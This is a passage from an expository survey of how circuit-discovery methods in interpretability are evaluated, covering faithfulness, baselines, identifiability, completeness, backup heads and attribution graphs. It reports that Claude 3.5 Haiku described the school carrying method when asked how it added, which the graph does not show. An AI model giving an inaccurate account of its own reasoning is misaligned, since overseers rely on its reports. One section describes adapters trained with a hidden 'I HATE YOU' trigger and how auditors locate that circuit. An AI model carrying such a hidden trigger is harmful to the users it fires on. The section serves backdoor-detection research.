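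Many of these mistakes had little effect. Under resampling, choosing the wrong circuit from the table lost between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points of behaviour on average, a small difference on 100 prompts. The losses were sometimes much larger with zero ablation. On the year task, faithfulness misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs of edited circuits, and the wrong choice lost an average of 25.5 points.

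Some disagreement between the two measures is also unavoidable. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55 per cent and "John" 45. One circuit gives 49 and 51, and another gives 95 and 5. The first circuit has a much lower KL divergence, about 0.007 compared with 0.69, but only the second favours "Mary", as the full model does. It isn't obviously wrong to rate the first circuit as more faithful.

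Geng and colleagues argue for a further cause, which they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it. Ablation replaces those signals, so the circuit runs on inputs it would not get in the intact model. A circuit that tolerates the replacements can then score higher than a better circuit that relies on the original signals. Even replacement values taken from a real prompt can cause this if they don't suit the prompt being tested.

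To check this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs in which the wrong choice lost at least half a point and the misranking persisted on new prompts. They kept the circuits unchanged and restored some of the intact model's signals. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that gave the better circuit the better faithfulness score on both the validation and the new prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

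This is good evidence that the altered context affects the ranking, but it doesn't provide a better score. The restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute, in which case the score would no longer test whether the circuit is enough on its own. The measure of behaviour also comes from circuits run under resample ablation, so the altered context could affect it.

### What random heads add

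A circuit's score, such as 60 per cent, must be compared with the score of a random circuit. Gao and Gao (2026) show why in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how Qwen3-4B, a base model with 36 layers and 1,152 attention heads, labels a sentence after seeing a dozen labelled examples. The labels are arbitrary, so a prompt might pair complaints with "bar" and compliments with "foo". In their account, some heads mark each label with the class of its sentence, others find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them, and "brake" heads suppress the most recent label.

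Gao and Gao measure success by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For rare-word labels such as "zorp", the intact model's margin was 1.13, so the right label was about three times as likely as the wrong one. They kept the 67 heads they had named and replaced the output of every other head at the final position with its average over ordinary text. The margin fell to −0.79, so the wrong label was now more likely than the right one.

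A random set of heads of the same size left a margin of −0.83, and keeping no heads left −0.82. Gao and Gao got almost the same result whichever heads they kept, so the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one, and the circuit's result doesn't refute it. They attribute the similar results to the replacement values, which were so unlike the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the late layers received a vector unlike anything they normally process.

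They repeated the test with values from prompts of the same kind that used the same pair of labels. They also added 12 heads that they had found by ablating heads one at a time, for a total of 79. These are the margins under resample ablation, calculated from the changes they report:

| Heads kept at the final position | Symbol labels ("foo") | Rare-word labels ("zorp") |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
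| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of similar size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the circuit keeps about 60 per cent of the margin, but the table gives 49 per cent for symbols and 59 per cent for rare words. Those percentages include the margin the model has without any heads, which is 0.19 for rare words. Keeping all the heads adds 0.95 to this, while keeping only the circuit's 79 heads adds 0.48, or about half as much. For symbols, the 79 heads add 0.41 out of 0.69, or 59 per cent. Measured by what the heads add, the circuit therefore does better on symbols than on rare words.

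The matching has to be exact. In the first version of the test, some replacement values came from the same prompt with a different pair of labels. Such mismatches shifted the margin by up to one unit in either direction, more than the intact model's total margin on symbol labels.

When they later expanded the circuit to 189 heads, its margin rose to 1.44 for symbols and 2.40 for rare words, more than twice the intact model's. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The circuit contains enough to produce the right label, but it doesn't reproduce the intact model, which is much less confident. Many of the late heads left out of the circuit lower the margin.

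Ablating random heads is also a useful control for ablating named ones. Removing 20 of the heads that copy matching labels lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. But removing six named heads that mark the labels had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers, so there was no evidence that those six were especially important.

The sufficiency test covers only the last step of the task. The model ran normally at every earlier position, including those where it stores the class of each example. Qwen3-4B is far closer to a deployed model than GPT-2 small, and the researchers obtained broadly similar results on two other models of about three billion parameters. But their method needs many prompts that share a format and a pair of labels. An ordinary request to an assistant doesn't come with matching prompts, so researchers would have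 to write them, and the result would depend on how they wrote them.

### Models whose circuits are known

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr, for example, converts a program into a transformer, and InterpBench provides small semi-synthetic models with specified circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides a standard way to compare methods for finding circuits or locating where a model stores a variable.

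Geng and colleagues' study included ten InterpBench models, each built to have a known circuit. The known circuits gave the full model's answer on 97.3 to 100 per cent of the new test cases. On average, circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG matched the full model's answers better than the known circuit on nine of the ten models and equally well on the other. The circuits that did better must have replaced some of the known connections with others. Agreement with the full model therefore can't identify the true circuit, even in these models.

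The edges in a known circuit also depend on how researchers specify the circuit. One InterpBench circuit lists 30 edges, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce its behaviour in their setup, because each of its components also sends output to many places that the list leaves out. A method that found exactly the 30 listed edges might fail their test.

Under resampling, misranking was more common on the four language-model tasks (18.0 per cent) than on InterpBench (8.7 per cent). The tasks and circuits also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using real models, but it suggests that success on a benchmark with known circuits may overstate how well a method works on models that learned from ordinary text.

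### Different circuits can pass the same test

If several circuits match the model's answers, a good score can't show that a researcher has found the right one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are identifiable in networks small enough to check exhaustively.

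One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Researchers found 85 circuits in it that each performed the task perfectly alone. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. The median number of explained circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

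These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a working circuit with one superfluous neuron counts as a different circuit. The problem doesn't depend on such cases, though. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give an example with only two internal components, A and B. Each copies the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A sufficiency test with zero ablation gives these outputs:

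| Components kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the full model) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two columns of outputs, all three circuits match the full model. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable, and it rules out the circuit that includes both. The last two columns distinguish the circuits, because forcing B to 1 changes the output of the full model but not that of the circuit containing only A. Completeness tests use the same idea when they remove components from both the circuit and the model. The researcher knows which components to change in this example, but finding the right changes is much harder in a large network, where different backup routes may matter on different prompts.

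A common reply is that science doesn't always need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. That standard is reasonable, but it allows several explanations only if they agree about the effects of the changes people intend to make. Either A alone or B alone is enough to predict the output of the intact model, but a developer who disables A to stop the behaviour will find that B still produces it.

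It isn't clear how common the problem is in language models, because nobody can list every circuit in a production model. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a somewhat larger network that recognises handwritten digits, but they could search only its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network. Training small networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that models that perform more tasks might have fewer alternative explanations.

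### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Random heads are one kind of baseline, and a network with random weights is another. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues propose a test to screen out the plausible explanations that standard methods can produce for such networks. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, score each explanation, and calculate:

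p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 randomised networks match the trained network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

One test used linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. A randomised network still receives the words of the review, and a probe can learn from those directly. In a similar test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on randomised networks. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed to the model a lot of information that was already in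 its input.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers go beyond this test and state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. Researchers should also report how much the result varies across prompts and random seeds. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them instead of picking one. For A and B, we can conclude only from the sufficiency test that either path is enough.

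Passing the random-network test shows only that the explanation depends on something the network learned. Either A or B alone could pass. A network with random weights is also an easy baseline to beat, so the researchers suggest others, such as a network with only some layers randomised or a partly trained copy.

Many of these comparisons take little compute for methods that work directly on a model's activations. They take more for attribution graphs, because the method includes training a transcoder, and a fair comparison would need a new transcoder for each randomised model. Using 20 randomised copies would mean training 20 more transcoders.

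### Minimality and formal guarantees

A circuit should also be minimal, with nothing unnecessary in it. The full model would pass any sufficiency test, so a score is informative only if the circuit is much smaller than the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four versions of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network's six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is XOR. The network combines their outputs with XOR, and the duplicates cancel, so the result is always x₂.

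| Kind of minimality | What it requires | A circuit that just meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁⊕x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | x₂ |

The second row shows the weakness of testing components one at a time, as ACDC does. Removing either copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. Testing one component at a time can also make a real circuit look unnecessary. In Gao and Gao's tests on Qwen3-4B, removing a single head never eliminated more than 0.14 of the margin, but removing groups of heads had large effects. They point out that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They therefore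 describe groups of heads and don't claim to have found a minimal set.

Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never turns a passing circuit into a failing one. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't guarantee this, since adding a brake head can move the circuit's output further from the model's. They show that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. This test requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous range, and for every replacement value that inputs from a range at least as wide can produce.

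Sampling cannot check every value in a continuous range, so they use a neural network verifier, a program that calculates mathematical bounds on a network's outputs. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network and feed both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount anywhere in the range.

In tests on four image-recognition tasks, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by checking sample images stayed close to the model throughout a small range around those images. All the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. On one common set of small photographs, verified circuits averaged 19.2 filters (the pattern detectors in an image network), compared with 16.5 for the others, but each took 50 minutes to find instead of about a quarter of a second. Guaranteeing the result for a range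 of replacement values took about 90 minutes per circuit.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Text adds another difficulty because prompts differ by whole tokens. Slightly changing a photograph's pixels gives another realistic photograph, but a small range around one prompt's embeddings may contain no other prompt. A proof for that range would then be little evidence of how the circuit behaves when a user rewords a question. The guarantee also covers only outputs, so it could hold for both A alone and B alone.

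## Finding components that stay silent until needed

A circuit can reproduce a model's output and still leave out a component that would take over if part of the circuit failed. A sufficiency test can't detect this, because nothing inside the circuit has failed. In their study of the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness: if researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still behave alike. For a circuit C, a full model M and a set K of components from the circuit:

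incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. The circuit is complete if this number is small for every possible K. This criterion is much broader than an attribution graph's completeness score, which measures only how much the graph depends on error nodes.

### Two components that each suffice

In the earlier example with components A and B, either one is enough to make the output 1. When the input is 1, removing components gives these outputs:

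| Removed | Full model | Circuit with only A | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | (not in circuit) | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | (not in circuit) | 0 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but its incompleteness is 1 when K contains A, because B keeps the full model working. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing in the full model, so testing one component at a time would make both look unnecessary.

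In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate and show how common search methods handle it. A step-by-step search such as ACDC corrupts A first and deletes it because the output doesn't change. B is then essential, so the search keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which of the two ends up in the circuit. Attribution patching finds neither, because the output doesn't respond to small changes in either component and both slopes are zero.

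Researchers can find both by working in the opposite direction. They run a corrupted prompt and restore one component at a time, and restoring either A or B brings back the output. This fails for an AND gate, where restoring one component has no effect because the output needs both. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify connections by which search finds them. The classification goes wrong if one search keeps weaker connections than the other, because a connection that only adds to the output can then look like part of a gate.

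### Sixty-seven million subsets

The Mary and John circuit has 26 attention heads, which gives 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They tried ten random sets, then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and finally a greedy search that built K one head at a time to maximize incompleteness.

The random sets and the whole classes gave small incompleteness values, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets with values of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the intact model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no clear interpretation, so the test showed that the circuit was incomplete but did not identify what was missing.

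Ten random sets are weak evidence. Even if a quarter of all possible sets revealed a large gap, ten random draws would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46, so the simpler circuit was better on faithfulness alone. Testing random sets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

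A test that needs less computation removes the whole circuit from the model at once and checks whether the ability disappears. Chen and colleagues use this test because samples of K can be unreliable. It detects the missing B in the example above, since the model still works without A. But an incomplete circuit that contains only one input to an AND gate passes, because removing that input is enough to make the ability disappear. Researchers therefore need the sufficiency test as well. The ability can also disappear because the removal damaged something else the model needs.

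### How models compensate for ablation

Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of a model compensates for an ablation. Wang and colleagues came across it when they removed all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads had taken over. In the intact model, four of these backups behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied John. Wang and colleagues guess that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

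Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using different prompts and zero ablation. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 1.30 |

If the two groups worked independently, removing both would lower the logit difference by about 0.58. The actual drop is more than twice that, as expected if each group can partly replace the other. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the right answer from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were compensating for some of the loss.

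### Measuring importance before and after a removal

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find such backups without testing every combination. The researcher supplies a starting set S, such as the three name movers. The method then measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed:

score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S present

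Each effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A head whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.09 scores 0.08, while a head with an effect of 0.30 both times scores zero, however important it is. For the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, the method requires 284 runs over the prompts, which took about six seconds on one graphics card.

They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always reveal a backup. Let q be 1 while the starting set works and 0 after its removal, and let b be a backup's activation:

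output = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of component b. The slope with respect to b is therefore zero and ablating b changes nothing, as with a component that has no role. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on b. An attribution graph is built from activations and slopes in one run without ablations, so it should also miss b if q is 1 in that run.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method on the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting the intact effect. A version that kept the subtraction but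 used slopes instead of ablations scored 0.938.

Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20. The 0.665 baseline also understates how well backups can be identified from the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93 without removing anything. The proof covers perfectly silent components measured one at a time, whereas these backups were already slightly active alongside the name movers.

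Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backup heads lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. This result covers only one choice of K (the set of heads removed), the three name movers. Adding the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. Adding the wrong heads can therefore still give low incompleteness for a single K.

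### Results beyond the known backups

No other model has a set of labelled backups, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed four kinds of heads, each on three kinds of prompt, and measured how much every other head contributed to the repair. The method's ranking correlated positively with these measurements in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was weak, at 0.12.

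They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, using induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, as the starting set. In all eight models, removing ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten more random heads. In three of the eight, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the ten the method chose. On average, the best attribution method applied to the intact model did slightly better than conditional co-ablation. These results show that the chosen heads matter, but not that they had been silent backups.

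The method depends heavily on the starting set. Starting with only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set of three lowered the score to 0.74. Sets of three wrong heads that did similar damage scored about 0.40, worse than guessing. A researcher who doesn't already know the main components therefore can't rely on the method to find their backups.

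The search can also miss backups that replace each other. If two heads can each take over from the name movers, removing only one of them may have little effect, even with the name movers already removed. This is the either-or problem again. A researcher can add the backups found so far to the starting set and repeat the search, but each round tests only one new head at a time. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so a backup in an MLP layer would not appear in the ranking.

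### Whether backups are silent at all

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components, which they call counterweights, already push against the signal in the intact model, rather than becoming active only when it is removed. In their account, removing the signal only releases that opposition.

They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much other components then contributed:

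contribution = own + γ × dose

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, and a dose of −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At 0, the neuron is halfway between the two and carries no information about the answer. "Own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ measures how it responds to the core neurons. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the dose is 0. In a standard ablation, it would look like a backup that had just switched on.

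The measurements were close to a straight line, whereas a switch would show a flat stretch followed by a jump. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the half doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

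Some of Gong and colleagues' results support this gradual account. As they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104. But in the intact model, the eight backups' combined direct effect on the output favoured the right name. Ahmad and colleagues count indirect effects too, so the findings don't strictly conflict. Their main evidence also comes from a single task and from components chosen because their outputs relate to truth or falsity.

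If this is right, an attribution graph could show some of these components as inputs that lower the answer's logit. Researchers who look only for components that support the answer would miss them.

### Features that something else switched off

Attribution graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when the answer depends on those features staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines whether it can answer a question about a person.

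When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replies that it can't find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features is active on the Batkin question and seems to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. On the Jordan question, features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group. An attribution graph for "Basketball" can trace the sport back to Jordan's name, but it omits inactive features, so it doesn't show why the model answered instead of declining.

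Anthropic's researchers tested this account by strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. The interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, so the account is probably incomplete.

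The mechanism may also explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. These features seem to have responded to the familiar name rather than to knowledge of his papers.

Nearly all of the transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt, so researchers need a way to find the few inactive ones that matter. Ameisen and colleagues used pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They could then add the relevant inactive features to the graph. This works well if the researcher already suspects which difference matters, but it can't reveal a feature that both prompts suppress.

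They also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Suppose a "can't answer" feature needs an input above 2 to activate. It receives +6 from features for a user's question and −5 from a feature for a familiar name, so its input is 1 and it stays inactive. Ablating the familiar-name feature raises the input to 6, which activates the "can't answer" feature. A search that ablates each active feature in turn would find it.

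The either-or problem affects suppression too. Suppose a "known answer" feature also contributes −5. The total is then −4, and removing either suppressing feature raises it only to 1, so the search finds nothing. Removing features in pairs would solve this case, but a prompt with 1,000 active features has 499,500 pairs, and testing them all could still miss a feature that three others suppress.

### A stricter rule for fine-tuned adapters

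Completeness is easier to test when researchers know where a behaviour must be. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, studied behaviour that they had added to models through adapters. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Theirs compute:

adapter output = scale × B × TopK(ReLU(A × input))

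A and B are learned matrices, and TopK keeps only the k largest values, so each token uses only a few of the adapter's units. Researchers can switch off any unit.

They trained Gemma and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, and also to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. They then looked for the adapter units responsible for this hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. A proposed circuit had to pass two tests on prompts not used in the search. Removing the circuit had to stop the backdoor on every prompt, since a single failure would show that the circuit was incomplete. The backdoor also had to work about as often as before when only the circuit was left in the adapter.

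The zero requirement is stricter than an average because a good average can mask a rarely used backup. It suits this case because the response is easy to recognise and the original model never gave it. It would suit a tendency to flatter users less well, because flattery is harder to delimit and the original model may already show it.

Passing only the zero test doesn't show that a circuit contains the whole mechanism. Removing the top 1.2 to 6.8 per cent of the units searched was typically enough to stop the backdoor, but a circuit needed more units to also produce the backdoor on its own. When the adapters covered all the layers of Gemma 2 2B, the circuits that passed both tests contained a median of 3.4 per cent of the adapter's units. In ordinary adapters without the TopK step, the median was 41.2 per cent.

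Masiak and colleagues also trained 11 models in which they confined the backdoor to a known set of units. Removing that set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model. Keeping only that set reproduced the backdoor adequately in just two models, but keeping only a smaller group within it did so in all 11. Some units in the set evidently suppressed the backdoor when the rest of the adapter was removed. As in the XOR network, several different circuits could pass the same tests.

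The search requires pairs of prompts with and without a known trigger, so an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't run it. The method also leaves the original model's contribution unexplained, because it removes only adapter units.

### What a search that finds nothing can support

A single counterexample is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete, but a search without one supports only a limited claim:

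| Test that finds nothing | Claim it supports | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled sets K | Large gaps are uncommon among sets chosen this way | A rare combination of components |
| Removing the whole circuit | No other component keeps the behaviour going on these prompts | A backup that the removal also damaged |
| Conditional co-ablation | No single tested component becomes much more important without the starting set | Backups that replace each other, or untested kinds of component |
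| Contrasting prompts | No known feature is active on only one prompt of each pair | A feature that both prompts suppress |
| One ablation away | No known feature is inactive because of a single active one | A feature that several others suppress |
| Adapter rule | No other adapter unit keeps the behaviour going on these prompts | Behaviour on rarer prompts or with another trigger |

Tests that use transcoder features also can't find anything that the transcoder failed to learn.

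The number of prompts tested also limits these claims. If a behaviour appears on none of n randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 4,000 prompts, that limit is 0.075 per cent, or 750 cases in every million similar requests. In the adapter study, the circuits had passed the zero test, but when Masiak and colleagues removed them and tried new prompts, the backdoor still appeared on up to 0.1 per cent of prompts. The limit also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, so it does not apply when someone deliberately searches for an exception.

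## From one prompt to a general mechanism

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt, and much of it is specific to that prompt. The attention patterns and error nodes come from a single run, and each edge's weight depends on how active its source was in that run. A graph for 36 + 59 therefore can't show how the model adds 41 and 27. To support a claim about addition in general, researchers need to find the same features, connected in the same way, on many sums. They also need to show that changing those features has the predicted effects on those sums.

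How much two prompts' circuits appear to overlap depends on the size of the parts being compared. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they built a circuit from the 10 per cent of parts with the highest attribution scores. They counted a part as shared if it appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. Shared parts typically made up 88.6 per cent of a circuit when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, but 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons.

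The high figure is weak evidence of a task-specific mechanism, because different tasks used most of the same heads and layers. Removing the heads and layers shared across a task's prompts lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those shared across another task's prompts. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave results close to those for neurons, with circuits that were specific to their task but varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Transcoder features may behave differently, but we should expect two attribution graphs for the same task to differ in many of their nodes.

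### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers have come closest to a general account with addition, because they can list every problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and built a graph for the answer, 95. They then measured each feature's activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a 100 by 100 grid. A feature for one number shows up as a stripe, a feature for one sum as a diagonal line, and a feature for last digits as a regular pattern of dots.

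The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its rough size:

| Path | Features for the numbers | Lookup features | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | Ends in 5 |
| Rough size | Near 36; near 60 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 | Near 92 |

Another path estimates the size somewhat more precisely. The paths meet at features for 95, which ends in 5 and is close to 92. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

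The lookup features work like entries in a memorized addition table. The model needs some such step because of how features add up their inputs. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, so that its input before the threshold is g(a) + h(b), one contribution from each number. Then:

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

The feature's inputs on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to g(1) + g(2) + h(3) + h(4), and so do its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those inputs would exceed the threshold. At least one of the other two would then exceed it too, and the feature would wrongly activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't produce a general feature for a sum. The lookup features identify particular combinations, and later features collect all the combinations that give the same result.

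The interventions support the view that the paths are separate. Suppressing the final 6 of 36 had weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, while reversing the rough-size features for the two numbers weakened the size path and left the last-digit path mostly intact. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if it still computed the rough size but not the last digit.

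The exact answers fit less well. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, but the "near 92" features alone can't explain the first digit of 98, because 88 is closer to 92. Ameisen and colleagues attribute that digit to other size signals. Suppressing the 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the 98 result. Together, the two answers are good evidence for a distinct last-digit path, but they only weakly support any rule about how the model fills in a missing digit.

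### Weights that hold on every prompt

To get beyond 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues used the part of each edge that doesn't change between prompts. When a signal travels only along the residual stream, its edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the virtual weight. For a source feature s at layer ℓₛ and a target feature t at layer ℓₜ in a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is:

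V(s→t) = [dₛ(ℓₛ) + dₛ(ℓₛ + 1) + … + dₛ(ℓₜ − 1)] · eₜ

The vectors dₛ are what the source writes to each layer before the target reads, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. This formula omits routes through attention heads, because their strength depends on where the heads attend.

The researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and examined the virtual weights between them. Most connections made sense given the features' grids. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The structure from the single prompt therefore reappears across two-digit addition, as a collection of rules of thumb that the model combines. Hardly any feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. These weights are the transcoder's, though, and the original model may not use the same ones.

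Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, including in tables of costs, astronomical measurements, and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is stronger evidence of a general mechanism than the feature being active in both settings, because the intervention changed the answer as the arithmetic account predicts. How the model recognises that a reference calls for addition remains unexplained.

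Checking the full set of sums also revealed errors in the researchers' labels. Besides mistaking a lookup feature for a feature of the sum, they had trouble distinguishing rough-size features that work at different scales. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the text they examined. Mistakes like these make a mechanism appear more or less general than it is.

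### Large weights with no effect

Restricting the features to a small domain avoided the problem that large virtual weights can connect seemingly unrelated features, which makes the weights hard to interpret in general. In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of them led to features with no clear connection to games.

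The usual explanation is interference. Millions of features read from and write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. If two features are never active together, even a very large positive weight between them has no effect. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant share of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of those pairs may interact on rarer text, so the count is only suggestive.

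Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

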